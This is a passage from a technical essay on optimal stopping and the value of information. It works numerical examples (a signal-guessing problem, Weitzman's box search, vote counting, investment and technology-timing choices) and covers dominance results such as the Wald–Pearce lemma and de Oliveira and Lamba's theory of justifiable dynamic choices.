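The two thresholds stay fixed over time only if the agent knows how much is at stake in each state. In *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015) studied an agent choosing between two goods without knowing how much better one is than the other. If the evidence is still evenly balanced after a long time, the goods are probably almost equally good, and the agent has little to gain from finding out which is better. It should therefore be willing to decide on weaker evidence as time passes. In the guessing problem, a right guess is always worth 1, so an agent whose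 signals have cancelled out is in the same position as at the start and should continue as before.

Fudenberg and colleagues also show that any pattern of thresholds can be optimal if the cost of signals changes over time in the right way. So an observer who knows only when an agent stops, and not its costs, can't conclude that it stopped at the wrong time.

### The guessing problem solved

In the guessing problem, the belief depends only on the lead and the two states are symmetrical, so the best rule for an undecided agent is to stop when either state leads by some number m. To choose m, the agent needs to know how accurate its guess would be at each lead and how many signals it would take to reach that lead.

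At a lead of m, the odds in favour of the leading state are (7/3)ᵐ to 1, so the probability that the guess is right is

a(m) = 1 / (1 + (3/7)ᵐ).

To find the average number of signals, suppose the true state is A. Each signal raises the lead of A by one with probability 0.7 and lowers it by one with probability 0.3, an average rise of 0.4. When the agent stops, the lead of A is m if the guess is right and −m if it is wrong, which averages m(2a(m) − 1). The average number of signals is therefore

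N(m) = m(2a(m) − 1) / 0.4.

The agent's expected payoff after costs is a(m) − cN(m).

| Lead at which the agent stops | Chance of a right guess | Average number of signals | Price below which this beats stopping one lead earlier | Expected payoff after costs at c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 3.45 | 0.059 | 0.776 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 6.41 | 0.028 | 0.799 |
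| 4 | 0.967 | 9.35 | 0.014 | 0.780 |

Each threshold price is the extra accuracy divided by the average number of extra signals. For example, waiting for a lead of three instead of two raises the accuracy by 0.082 and takes 2.96 more signals on average, so it is worthwhile if each signal costs less than 0.082 / 2.96 = 0.028. The agent should guess at once if signals cost more than 0.2 each, stop at a lead of one if they cost between 0.059 and 0.2, and so on. A price of 0.02 lies between 0.014 and 0.028, so a lead of three is best.

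At this cost per signal, stopping at a lead one smaller or one larger than the best one lowers the expected payoff by only about 0.02. An agent who had to choose the number of signals in advance would do best with five, for an expected payoff of 0.737. Being able to stop in response to the results is thus worth about 0.06.

It is possible to confirm that no other rule beats a lead of three, however complicated it is. *A New Look at Optimal Stopping Problems* (1997) describes a method that writes the expected loss of every stopping rule as the average of a single function, evaluated at the point where the rule stops. No rule can do better than one that always stops where this function is lowest. With payoffs instead of losses, the function for the guessing problem is

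h(k) = a(k) − c × k(2a(k) − 1) / 0.4,

where k is the lead at which the agent stops. The formula for the average number of signals works for any stopping rule, provided that the agent averages k(2a(k) − 1) over all the leads at which the rule might stop. Every rule therefore yields some average of h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on. At a price of 0.02, the largest of these is h(3) = 0.799, which the agent secures by always stopping at a lead of three. In many problems the evidence can jump past the best stopping point, so this simple argument fails. Here the lead changes by only one at a time and cannot skip three.

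### When looking one step ahead is enough

The one-step rule, which is based only on the value of the next signal, does badly in the guessing problem because some signals are valuable only together. If each signal costs 0.02, an agent who follows the rule buys one signal and stops at a lead of one, for an expected payoff of 0.68 instead of 0.799.

The rule can stop too early but never too late. If the next signal alone is worth more than it costs, buying it and then acting is better than acting now, so the agent is right to continue.

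In 1961, Chow and Robbins identified a class of problems, the *monotone case*, in which the one-step rule is usually optimal. Thomas Ferguson's textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* defines a problem as monotone if, once the one-step rule requires stopping, it would also require stopping at every later stage, whatever further signals showed. The guessing problem at a price of 0.02 is not monotone. At a lead of one, the next signal has no value by itself, but if the agent buys it anyway and it cancels the lead, the signal after that is worth 0.2.

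Christensen and Irle (2017), in *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping*, give a short proof by adding up the gains from each step. Let Xₙ be the agent's expected payoff, after costs, if it acts after n signals. Let

Yₙ = E[Xₙ₊₁ | the first n signals] − Xₙ

be the expected gain from buying exactly one more. If the agent stops after T signals, where T may depend on what the signals show, its overall expected payoff is

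E[X_T] = E[X₀] + E[Y₀ + Y₁ + … + Y_{T−1}].

In a monotone problem, the one-step gains are positive up to some point and never positive again. An agent following the one-step rule collects all the positive gains and none of the negative ones, so no other rule can give a larger total gain. The same rule is best whether the agent can gather at most ten signals or at most a thousand.

With no limit on the number of steps, the result needs an extra condition. In a gamble equivalent to an example in Ferguson's chapter, a debtor owes 0.9 and may toss a fair coin. Heads cancels the debt, and tails raises it to 1.9. One toss leaves an average debt of 0.95, so under the one-step rule the debtor pays now. After tails, another toss would either cancel the debt or raise it to 3.9, for an average of 1.95, so the debtor should again pay under the rule. The same is true at every later stage, which makes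 the problem monotone. Yet a debtor who could keep tossing until heads came up would be certain to end up owing nothing. The one-step rule fails because the possible debt has no upper limit. This failure doesn't occur if the payoffs from acting are bounded and each signal has the same positive cost.

If a problem is not monotone, the agent can look further ahead before stopping, but even two steps may not be enough. Ferguson's chapter describes an analyst who is estimating how often a rare event occurs and expects about one event per hundred observations. The loss is the squared error of the estimate, and each observation costs 0.000001. Neither one more observation nor a plan for up to two is worth the cost. But if the first observation showed an event, the analyst would become much less certain of the rate, and 40 more observations would then be worthwhile. Taking one observation, and 40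 more if it shows an event, is therefore better than stopping now, though only by about 0.15% of the expected loss.

### A stopping point that ignores the data

In some monotone problems, the agent can work out the right number of signals before seeing any of them. Suppose it wants to estimate an unknown quantity, and its loss is the square of its estimation error. Its prior for the quantity is normal with variance 1. Each signal equals the quantity plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and costs 0.01.

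The best estimate is the posterior mean, and the expected squared error is the posterior variance. After n signals the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1), whatever the signals were. The total expected loss from stopping after n signals is therefore

1/(n + 1) + 0.01n.

The next signal lowers the variance by

1/(n + 1) − 1/(n + 2) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

This reduction shrinks with every signal, so the problem is monotone and the agent should continue as long as the reduction is larger than 0.01. After eight signals, the next one would reduce the variance by 1/90, which is more than 0.01. After nine, the next would reduce it by only 1/110, so the agent should stop there, with a total expected loss of 0.10 + 0.09 = 0.19.

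The results change the estimate but not the stopping point. Even if all nine signals are far from what the agent expected, the agent in the model has no reason to buy a tenth. This depends on knowing the size of the errors. An agent who did not know it might take widely scattered signals as evidence of large errors, which would change the value of the next signal.

Proofreading can work the same way. Suppose the number of misprints in a book follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, with a mean of 20. Each reading catches each remaining misprint with probability one half, independently of the others, and costs as much as leaving one misprint in the book. On average, the first reading will catch 10 misprints, the second 5, the third 2.5, the fourth 1.25 and the fifth 0.625, so the publisher should pay for four readings. The number caught so far doesn't affect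 this decision, because under this model it is independent of the number that remain.

The results do affect when to stop if the agent is estimating the mean of a Poisson distribution. High counts suggest a high mean, and a high mean makes the counts more variable, so an agent who sees high counts should take more observations.

### Sources that differ

So far, every signal has had the same cost and accuracy. If the sources differ, the agent also has to decide which to consult first. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in which each source is a closed box that costs something to open and contains a prize of unknown value. The agent may open as many boxes as it likes, one at a time, and keeps the best prize it has found. A firm choosing among suppliers faces a similar problem if it has to pay for an inspection to learn what each one could offer.

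Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation value*. If the prize is X and opening the box costs c, the reservation value v is the solution of

E[max(X − v, 0)] = c.

If an agent already has a prize worth v, the box's reservation value, opening the box gains it c on average. This equals the cost of opening the box, so the agent is indifferent to opening it. The agent should open boxes from the highest reservation value to the lowest, and stop once its best prize is worth at least as much as the highest reservation value among the closed boxes.

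Suppose two boxes each cost 1 to open. The steady box contains 10 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 7. The risky box contains 20 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise, an average of 4. For the steady box, the equation is 0.5(10 − v) = 1, so its reservation value is 8. For the risky box, it is 0.2(20 − v) = 1, so its reservation value is 15.

The agent should therefore open the risky box first, although its average prize is much lower. If the agent finds 20, it stops. Otherwise it opens the steady box. The agent's expected payoff is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (7 − 1) − 1 = 7.8. If it opened the steady box first, it would then want to open the risky box whatever it had found, and its expected payoff would be 7.6. Starting with the risky box is better because the agent may not have to pay to open the steady one.

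Following the rule can also mean leaving a box closed that might contain something better. An agent who already had a prize worth 9 should not open the steady box, because opening it would cost 1 for a 50% chance of gaining 1, an average gain of 0.5.

To see why the rule is optimal, imagine an investor who offers to pay the opening cost of each box. In return, if the agent keeps the prize from that box, it must hand over any value above v. By the definition of v, the investor breaks even on average if the agent always keeps a prize worth more than v, and loses money otherwise, so the deal never makes the agent worse off on average. With the deal, opening is free and each prize is worth at most v to the agent, so the agent can get at most the largest of these capped prizes. Under Weitzman's rule the agent always gets the largest capped prize, and the investor breaks even on average. The agent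 would therefore do equally well without the investor, and no other plan could do better. In the example, the risky prize has a capped value of 15 or 0 and the steady prize 8 or 4. The average of the larger one is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, as before.

If all the boxes are alike, the rule reduces to a fixed standard for accepting a prize. Ferguson's chapter derives it for someone selling an asset who pays for each new offer. If offers are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 and each costs 2 to obtain, the reservation value is 80, so the seller should accept the first offer of 80 or more.

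Weitzman's rule requires that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, so it does not apply to sources that all give evidence about the same state. With such sources, the agent generally has to work out the order and the stopping point together. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2021) identifies a class of problems in which the agent can work out each separately. In these problems, the agent wants to learn a total made up of several unknown parts, such as the number of cases of a disease across several cities, and each source gives evidence about one part. The agent's uncertainty and the errors in the signals follow normal distributions.

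Under fairly weak conditions on the prior, the agent should start with the most informative source and add the others at fixed times. As in the example with nine signals, the signals' values don't affect how fast uncertainty shrinks. The schedule therefore doesn't depend on those values, and it is the same for every decision the agent might have to make. The agent can work out the schedule first and then decide when to stop.

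### Why very hard problems also end quickly

*Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) shows that a search can be short because the problem is easy or because it is very hard. In the paper's model, an agent watches a continuous stream of noisy evidence, at a constant cost per unit of time, before choosing between two alternatives. Harder problems provide less information per unit of time. As problems get harder, the agent's choices become less accurate, but the average time it takes to decide first rises and then falls.

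The guessing problem shows the same pattern if the accuracy of the signals varies and the price stays at 0.02.

| Accuracy of each signal | Best lead at which to stop | Average number of signals | Chance of a right guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 2.2 | 0.997 |
| 90% | 2 | 2.4 | 0.988 |
| 80% | 3 | 4.8 | 0.985 |
| 70% | 3 | 6.4 | 0.927 |
| 65% | 3 | 7.3 | 0.865 |
| 60% | 2 | 3.8 | 0.692 |
| 55% | 1 | 1 | 0.550 |
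| 51% | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The agent buys the most signals at intermediate levels of difficulty. When signals are very accurate, it needs only a few to know the answer, and when they are very inaccurate, it buys hardly any because knowing the answer would cost more than it is worth.

This holds only if the agent knows how hard the problem is and adjusts its stopping point. An agent that always waited for a lead of three would take longer on harder problems. If signals were right 51% of the time, it would buy about nine of them on average, at a total cost of 0.18, and still guess right only 53% of the time.

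The speed of a decision is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of the problem or the ability of the person deciding. In Gonçalves's model, more able people always choose better, but they decide faster than others on easy problems and slower on hard ones. He cites the common observation that students who hand in an exam early tend to do either much better or much worse than the rest. To compare the difficulty of two problems, he suggests instead paying people slightly more for choosing one alternative and seeing how much their choices change. The extra payment changes choices more in the harder problem, where people are less sure which alternative is better.

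### Stopping without a prior

The recursion requires a prior, and an agent may have no good basis for one. Adusumilli (2025), in *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling*, finds a stopping rule that doesn't need one. The rule is for an experimenter who tests two treatments in order to adopt the better one. The experimenter knows how variable each treatment's outcomes are but not their averages, and each observation has the same cost.

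The rule minimises the largest expected *regret* over all possible pairs of averages. Regret is how much worse the experimenter does than someone who knew the better treatment from the start and adopted it without an experiment. It includes the cost of the observations and, if the experimenter adopts the worse treatment, the difference between the two averages. Adusumilli notes that maximising the worst-case payoff instead would lead to the trivial rule of never experimenting and always keeping the existing treatment.

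Under the best rule, the experimenter divides the observations between the treatments in proportion to the standard deviations of their outcomes, so a treatment with twice the standard deviation gets twice as many. This split does not change in response to the results. The experimenter stops when the total number of observations multiplied by the difference between the two average outcomes reaches a threshold, and then adopts the treatment with the higher average.

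If both standard deviations are σ and each observation costs c, the threshold is about 1.07σ(σ/c)^(1/3). With σ = 1 and c = 0.001, it is about 10.7. The experimenter would stop after 50 observations if the averages differed by at least 0.21, and after 200 if they differed by at least 0.054. The formula is exact when information arrives continuously, and a good approximation when an observation costs little compared with the benefit of adopting the better treatment.

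Adusumilli derives the rule from a game in which an opponent chooses the probabilities of the possible averages to make the experimenter's regret as large as possible. The opponent's best choice is to put equal probability on two cases, which have the same gap between the treatments but differ in which treatment is better. The worst gap for the experimenter is neither very large, since the better treatment would soon be clear, nor very small, since the choice would hardly matter. The experimenter then has to decide between two known hypotheses, which is Wald's original problem, and the best reply is to stop at a fixed threshold.

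In this worst case, the experimenter adopts the wrong treatment about 23% of the time, whatever the cost of observations, because the worst-case gap shrinks as that cost falls. With the numbers above, the worst-case gap is about 0.22 and the experiment takes about 26 observations on average. An experiment with a fixed number of observations would need about 43 to choose equally well, so the option to stop early reduces the average number of observations by about 40%.

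An experimenter who does have a prior may do better with a different rule. For instance, if the prior for each average is a normal distribution, the threshold should change over time, for the reason Fudenberg and colleagues give. By contrast, an experimenter following the minimax-regret rule treats evenly balanced results as noise and continues, no matter how many observations they have made.

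## Proving that stopping strictly dominates continuing

A stopping point based on the agent's present beliefs may be wrong if those beliefs are wrong. Sometimes the agent can decide whether to stop without relying on its beliefs, by proving that stopping is better in every state. If one action is best in every state that is still possible, taking that action without buying any signals is a strictly dominant strategy. If the best action differs between states, no strategy is strictly dominant, but the agent may still be able to prove that every strategy that buys signals is strictly dominated.

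### When one action is best in every state

Suppose that one action has a higher payoff than any other in every state the evidence has not ruled out, and that gathering another signal always subtracts something from the payoff. Any strategy other than taking this action at once has some chance of taking a different action or gathering a signal first. Either one lowers the payoff in every remaining state, since no signal can lead to a better action. Taking the action at once therefore has a higher expected payoff than any other strategy in each of those states.

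If looking is free, an agent who looks and then takes the same action does exactly as well as one who takes it immediately. Stopping is then only weakly dominant, meaning that no strategy does better in any state but at least one does equally well.

In either case, the agent can decide without examining the signals or knowing how probable the states are. Suppose a doctor has narrowed a patient's illness to two infections, and the same drug is the best treatment for both. Even a perfectly accurate test to tell them apart would add to the cost without improving the treatment.

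The evidence must rule out every state in which another action would be better. Signals that are right 70% of the time never rule out a state. In the guessing problem, an agent with a lead of 20 for A is almost certain of A, but guessing B would still be better in state B, so guessing A is not strictly dominant.

### A vote count

Some evidence rules out states as it accumulates, so stopping can become strictly dominant. Suppose 1,000 people have voted for one of two candidates, A or B. An observer receives 1 for naming the winner and 0 for naming the loser, and pays a small amount for each ballot counted before naming a candidate.

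After 800 ballots, A has 480 votes and B has 320. With 200 ballots uncounted, B can still win by taking at least 181 of them. Naming A is not yet strictly dominant, because it would be wrong in some of the possible results. Stopping may still be best given the observer's present beliefs, if the observer thinks a win for B is unlikely enough.

After 850 ballots, A has 505 votes and B has 345. The lead is still 160, but only 150 ballots remain. A wins by between 10 and 310 votes in every possible result, so naming A without counting further is now strictly dominant. With two candidates, this happens once the leader has more than half of all the ballots, counted and uncounted.

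When A's lead equals the number of uncounted ballots, the result could still be a tie. Suppose the observer receives 1 for naming either candidate in a tie. Naming A is then at least as good as naming B in every possible result, so every strategy that pays for more counting is strictly dominated. Naming A is not strictly dominant, because naming B earns the same in a tie. With one more vote for A, a tie would be impossible and naming A would be strictly dominant.

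Whether the observer should stop also depends on what they have to decide. Someone who has to predict the margin of victory can still learn from the last 150 ballots.

In the guessing problem, the lead is only evidence about the state, whereas the ballots in an election together determine who won. If five signals point to A, two point to B and only three remain, further signals cannot make B the better guess, but the state may still be B. An agent who bought the last three signals and followed the majority of those three would be right 78% of the time in either state. In state B, where guessing A is wrong, this would be better than guessing A at once if signals were cheap. Stopping is therefore best given the agent's belief, but it is not strictly dominant.

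### The Wald–Pearce lemma

If no action is best in every state, the agent can use beliefs to check for dominance. A strategy is a *best reply* to a belief if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff at that belief. With finitely many strategies and states, a strategy is strictly dominated by another strategy, possibly a randomised one, if and only if it is not a best reply to any belief.

Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, calls this the Wald–Pearce lemma. Abraham Wald proved a related theorem in statistics in the 1940s, and David Pearce published the result for games in 1984, with other players' choices in place of the states.

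One half of the lemma is easy to prove. If a strategy does worse than some alternative in every state, it also does worse on average, whatever probabilities the agent gives the states, so it is never a best reply.

The other half of the lemma is more surprising. If a strategy is never a best reply, some other strategy is better at each belief, but not necessarily the same one. By the lemma, a single mixture of strategies is still better in every state, as the coin toss was in Dean's example. The strategy that always yields 1 in that example is never a best reply, because at any belief one of the other two has an expected payoff of at least 1.5.

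The proof imagines a game about some strategy s that is never a best reply. The agent proposes a replacement m, which may be a mixture, and an opponent chooses a belief q. The agent's payoff is the expected gain from the replacement,

D(m, q) = Σₓ q(x) [u(m, x) − u(s, x)],

where the sum is over the states x, and u(m, x) is the expected payoff of m in state x. The opponent wants this gain to be as small as possible. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, it makes no difference which of them has to choose first:

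min_q max_m D(m, q) = max_m min_q D(m, q).

On the left, the agent sees the opponent's belief before proposing a replacement. Since s is never a best reply, the agent can always gain something. The smallest of these gains is also positive, because the best available gain changes continuously with the belief and the set of beliefs includes its boundary. The right-hand side must therefore be positive too, so some replacement gains at every belief. These beliefs include those that are certain of one state, so the replacement is better than s in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* gives a version of the proof in which the dominating mixture is the agent's strategy in an equilibrium of this game.

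The lemma does not hold for weak dominance. In an example from Battigalli, one action yields 4 in the first state and 1 in the second, and another yields 4 and 0. The first action weakly dominates the other, but an agent certain of the first state would do equally well with either.

### Why the proof needs a coin

In the guessing problem, suppose that 70% signals cost 0.25 each. The table shows the expected payoffs of some strategies in each state.

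| Strategy | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Guess A at once | 1 | 0 |
| Guess B at once | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin and guess accordingly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Buy one signal and follow it | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Buy one signal and guess A anyway | 0.75 | −0.25 |

Buying one signal and following it has an expected payoff of 0.7 − c in either state, so tossing a coin, which has an expected payoff of 0.5, strictly dominates buying at any price c above 0.2. Always guessing A does not dominate buying at a price of 0.25, because in state B guessing A yields 0 while the buyer expects 0.45. Always guessing B fails in state A for the same reason. Always guessing A strictly dominates buying only at prices above 0.7, where the buyer's expected payoff is negative in both states.

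Guessing by a fair coin toss does not dominate every plan that involves buying a signal for 0.25. An agent who buys one signal and guesses A whatever it shows gets 0.75 in state A, more than the coin toss gives on average. Guessing A without buying a signal does dominate that plan.

Suppose a plan for buying signals has expected payoffs of x in state A and y in state B. An agent who instead guesses A with probability r and B otherwise has expected payoffs of r in state A and 1 − r in state B. Guessing is better than the plan in both states if r is above x and below 1 − y. Both x and y are less than 1 because buying signals costs something, so such an r exists whenever x + y is less than 1. The plan's expected payoff at even odds is the average of x and y, so some randomised guess dominates every plan whose expected payoff at even odds is less than 0.5.

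If 70% signals cost more than 0.2 each, every plan that buys them has an expected payoff below 0.5 at even odds and is therefore strictly dominated. At 0.2 or less, some plan that buys signals is a best reply to even odds, so it is not strictly dominated, and 0.2 is the exact threshold.

If c is above 0.5, the agent doesn't need to know how good the signals are. Even a perfect signal would leave the agent with less than the 0.5 from tossing a fair coin, as in the earlier case of a price of 0.6, so the coin toss dominates every plan that buys a signal. Always guessing A dominates buying a perfect signal only if c is above 1.

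Battigalli proves that a mixture of actions is optimal at a given belief only if every action in it is also optimal at that belief, so an agent with a belief never needs to randomise. In the guessing problem, the agent should guess the state it believes is likelier. Given that belief, this does at least as well as tossing the coin.

### The price at which no signal is worth buying

The same test works for other payoffs. In each state, the shortfall of a mixture of immediate actions is the best action's payoff minus the mixture's expected payoff. The test uses the mixture whose largest shortfall across states is smallest. If every signal costs more than that largest shortfall, the mixture strictly dominates every plan that buys a signal. By the minimax theorem, this shortfall equals the highest value that perfect information could have at any prior.

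In De Lara and Gossner's example with three actions, the first action yields 3 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the safe action yields 2 in both, and the third yields 0 in state 1 and 2.5 in state 2. Perfect information is most valuable when the probability of state 2 is 1/3. An agent with perfect information then expects 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2.5, or about 2.83, compared with 2 for acting now. The threshold is the difference, about 0.83.

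To confirm this, suppose the agent takes the first action with probability 1/6 and the safe action otherwise. It expects about 2.17 in state 1 and 1.67 in state 2, which is 0.83 less than the best possible payoff in each. At any price above 0.83, this mixture does better in both states than buying even a perfect signal. If the agent believes that the states are equally likely, perfect information is worth only 0.75, so it should refuse signals at any price above that, but this lower threshold depends on the belief.

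### Judging choices without knowing the information behind them

An agent can compare complete plans, but an outside observer often sees only what the agent did, not what it knew at the time or what it would have done after other signals. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, De Oliveira and Lamba (2025) ask when such an observer can show that the agent's choices were a mistake. In their model, the agent repeatedly receives a signal and then acts. The payoff depends on the state and the whole sequence of actions. The observer knows the payoffs but not the prior or the signals.

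Information *justifies* a course of action if a rational agent with that information could have followed an optimal plan that leads to this course with positive probability. The standard is lenient because the observer has to consider every possible prior and every possible series of signals.

Finding an alternative that would have been better in every state does not prove that a course of action was unreasonable. De Oliveira and Lamba call a course of action *apparently dominated* if another course, or a lottery over courses, gives a strictly higher payoff in every state. By the Wald–Pearce lemma, a course that is not apparently dominated is a best reply to some belief, so an agent who held that belief and learned nothing more could reasonably have taken it.

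In the paper's example, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds that cost 1 each. The project returns 4 if the executive invests in both rounds and conditions turn out good, and otherwise returns nothing.

| Conditions | Don't invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

An executive who invests once and then pulls back loses 1 whatever the conditions, and could have avoided the loss by never investing. Both decisions may have been reasonable, even if a critic would call the executive incompetent. Suppose early news made good conditions 90% likely. Investing twice then had an expected payoff of 1.6. If later news reduced this probability to 20%, completing the project would lose 1.2 on average, so it was right to pull back and lose only 1.

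### Deviation rules and true dominance

The critic advises against investing whenever one is going to pull back later. The executive could not have followed this advice, because it requires knowing the second round's news in the first round. De Oliveira and Lamba exclude such advice by using a *deviation rule*, which replaces every course of action the agent might take with another course or a lottery over courses. The replacement at each step may depend only on the choices the agent would have made up to that step and on the replacements already made.

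To stop the executive from investing and then pulling back, a deviation rule must therefore change the first investment. This also prevents the executive from investing twice, which would earn a profit of 2 in good conditions.

A course of action is *truly dominated* if some deviation rule raises its payoff in every state and does not lower the payoff of any other course in any state. Investing and pulling back is apparently dominated but not truly dominated. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that a course of action cannot be justified by any information if and only if it is truly dominated. If the agent makes only one choice, this result is the Wald–Pearce lemma.

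Their second example is a firm that must bet on technology X or technology Y. It receives 5 if it picks the better one and 3 if it picks the other. It may wait and decide later, but waiting multiplies the payoff by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Waiting and then choosing X appears dominated for every δ below 1, since choosing X at once pays more whichever technology is better. However, replacing "wait, then X" with "X now" and "wait, then Y" with "Y now" is not a valid deviation rule, because the firm may not know which technology it will choose when it decides to wait.

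A valid rule has to replace both kinds of waiting in the same way. If δ is below 0.6, the rule can be to choose X at once, because this pays at least 3 and waiting pays at most 5δ, which is less than 3. This rule fails for larger δ. With δ = 0.7, a firm that waits can receive 3.5, while one that chooses X at once receives only 3 if Y is better. But the firm can toss a fair coin to choose between X and Y at once, and expect 4 in either state. This is better than both kinds of waiting if 5δ is less than 4, so waiting is strictly dominated whenever δ is below 0.8.

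If δ is at least 0.8, some information would justify waiting. A firm that thinks the two technologies are equally likely to be better, and expects to learn which one is by waiting, receives 5δ if it waits and expects 4 if it chooses now. An observer who sees a rational firm wait can therefore infer that δ is at least 0.8, even without knowing the firm's information.

One direction of the theorem follows from the definition. Suppose a deviation rule dominates some course, and the agent has a plan that sometimes leads to that course. The agent could apply the rule to the plan at each step, using only what it already knows. It would never do worse, and it would do better whenever the plan would have led to the dominated course. The original plan was therefore not optimal.

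For the other direction, de Oliveira and Lamba replace each signal with a recommendation to take the action it would have led to. A deviation rule is any way of responding to these recommendations other than following them. If no information justifies a course, then for every set of recommendations that sometimes includes the course, some deviation rule improves the agent's average payoff, though the rule may differ from set to set. They then use an argument similar to the minimax step in the Wald–Pearce lemma to show that a single rule works for every such set. This rule can't reduce the payoff of any course in any state, because it would then fail when that course and state occurred together almost every time.

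The observer can search for such a rule with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Among the rules that never lower any other payoff, the program finds the one with the largest guaranteed improvement to the observed course. If that improvement is positive, the course is truly dominated. De Oliveira and Lamba report that in a stopping problem with two actions in each period, the observer needs to consider only as many rules as there are periods.

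An earlier draft of *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2019) showed that one rule can also be enough to rule out every unjustifiable course. If different rules dominate different courses, the agent can combine them into one by picking among them at random before starting. None of them ever lowers a payoff, and each has some chance of improving the course it dominates.

The result depends on the agent's attitude to risk. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that information can justify more courses of action for a more risk-averse agent. Suppose the firm's payoffs are amounts of money, and its utility is the square root of the amount. The coin toss between 5 and 3 is then as good as a certain 3.94. Waiting is unjustifiable only if 5δ is below 3.94, so the threshold for δ falls from 0.8 to about 0.787. An observer who wrongly assumed that the firm was indifferent to risk could judge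 a justifiable decision to wait as unjustifiable.

### How often a justifiable choice can occur

Investing and then pulling back can be justified, but no rational executive would start with a plan that was certain to end that way. So in a large group of rational firms, only some can invest and then pull back. De Oliveira and Lamba calculate that in the example this share is at most two thirds.

Suppose every firm invests at first and more than two thirds then pull back. If they had all stayed out instead, each firm that pulled back would have saved 1, and each firm that invested twice would have given up at most 2. The total saving would exceed the largest possible loss, so the firms should have expected to do better by staying out.

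A share of exactly two thirds is possible. Suppose good and bad conditions are equally likely, and the firms learn nothing before the first round. If conditions are good, each firm then has a two-thirds chance of receiving good news and otherwise receives bad news. If conditions are bad, every firm receives bad news. One third of the firms receive good news and invest again. For the others, the chance of good conditions is 25%, which makes pulling back exactly as good as investing again.

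For the firms choosing between technologies, the largest share that can wait and then choose X is 3 − 2/δ, if δ is at least 0.8. This share is 50% at δ = 0.8 and about 78% at δ = 0.9, and it approaches 100% as δ approaches 1. The limit applies only to waiting and then choosing one particular technology, so all the firms may reasonably wait at these values of δ, provided that enough of them then choose Y.

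The limit exists because firms gain nothing by waiting if they will almost certainly choose X anyway. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the firms had instead chosen at once, picking X with probability 0.95 and Y otherwise. Each firm that waited and chose X would have gained 0.4 in either state by choosing at once, while each firm that waited and chose Y would have lost at most 1.4. The gains outweigh the largest possible losses if more than 1.4/1.8 of the firms, or about 78%, waited and chose X.

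The observer can also use this limit to estimate the cost of delay. If 80% of the firms waited and chose X, and all of them were rational, δ must have been at least 0.91.

These limits assume that the firms have the same payoffs and receive independent signals. The limits hold even if some firms have better information than others. If the firms all rely on the same public news, they might all invest after a good report and pull back after a bad one, so a wave of abandoned projects is not by itself evidence of irrationality.

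An observer who also knows how conditions turned out for each firm can apply a stricter test. Suppose 60% of the firms pulled back, which is within the limit of two thirds, and the other 40% invested twice. If conditions were good for only half of that 40%, their profits and losses cancelled out. The average firm therefore lost 0.6 and would have done better by never investing. No information could justify this combination of choices and results.

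Continuing to the end can be apparently dominated too. De Oliveira and Lamba describe an employee whose task takes one round of effort if it is easy and two if it is hard. Suppose each round lowers the employee's payoff by 2 and finishing the task raises it by 3. Working two rounds leaves the employee with a payoff of -1, so doing nothing would have been better. But an employee who hoped the task was easy and learns after one round that it is hard should work the second, because finishing then adds a net 1. At most half of a large group of rational employees could end up working two rounds.

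### When the signals depend on earlier choices

De Oliveira and Lamba assume that the agent's actions do not affect what it learns. But buying a signal is an action that produces information, and an agent may accept a lower immediate payoff from an action because of what it will reveal. *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) extends the theorem to signals that depend on past actions.

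In their example, an agent chooses left, centre or right in each of two periods and receives the sum of the two payoffs. Centre pays 1 in one state, right pays 1 in the other, and left always pays 0. If the agent's choices do not affect its information, choosing left in the first period and centre in the second is truly dominated. Replacing left with a coin toss between centre and right would raise the agent's expected first-period payoff by 0.5 without changing what it knows in the second period.

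Now suppose that choosing left reveals the state and the other choices reveal nothing. If the states are equally likely, an agent who starts with left receives 0 and then 1, while an agent who starts with centre or right expects 0.5 in each period. Both strategies have an expected total payoff of 1, so choosing left first is justified.

An agent who chooses left in effect gives up a payoff of 0.5 for a perfect signal, which is the most any signal can be worth in the guessing problem. If the payoff from left were slightly below 0, no information could justify choosing it first.

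The stricter condition in this setting is that the course is *surely dominated*. The replacement must still improve the course in every state and never make any other course worse, whatever signals the agent receives after departing from its original plan. Makris and Renou prove that some information justifies a course if and only if it is not surely dominated. Every surely dominated course is truly dominated, but the example with left and centre shows that a truly dominated course need not be surely dominated.

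The difference disappears if stopping ends the problem and there is only one way to continue. An agent that still has a decision to make must then have continued at every earlier step, so its signals cannot depend on any other past choice. This applies to the firm deciding whether to wait, so its threshold of 0.8 holds in either setting. An observer needs the stricter test if the agent could choose between different experiments, because a choice that looks wasteful may have been the only way to obtain a particular signal.

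## Stopping when others' choices already settle the matter

The unknown fact in a decision is often what someone else will do or what they know. An agent can treat another person's action as the state and ask whether a signal about it could change the agent's own choice. In some games, no such signal could. In others, the agent can already predict the action, or other people's earlier choices outweigh anything one more signal could add.

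### Games in which one action is always best

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 5 and the other player 0. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A player who cares only about these payoffs should defect in either case.

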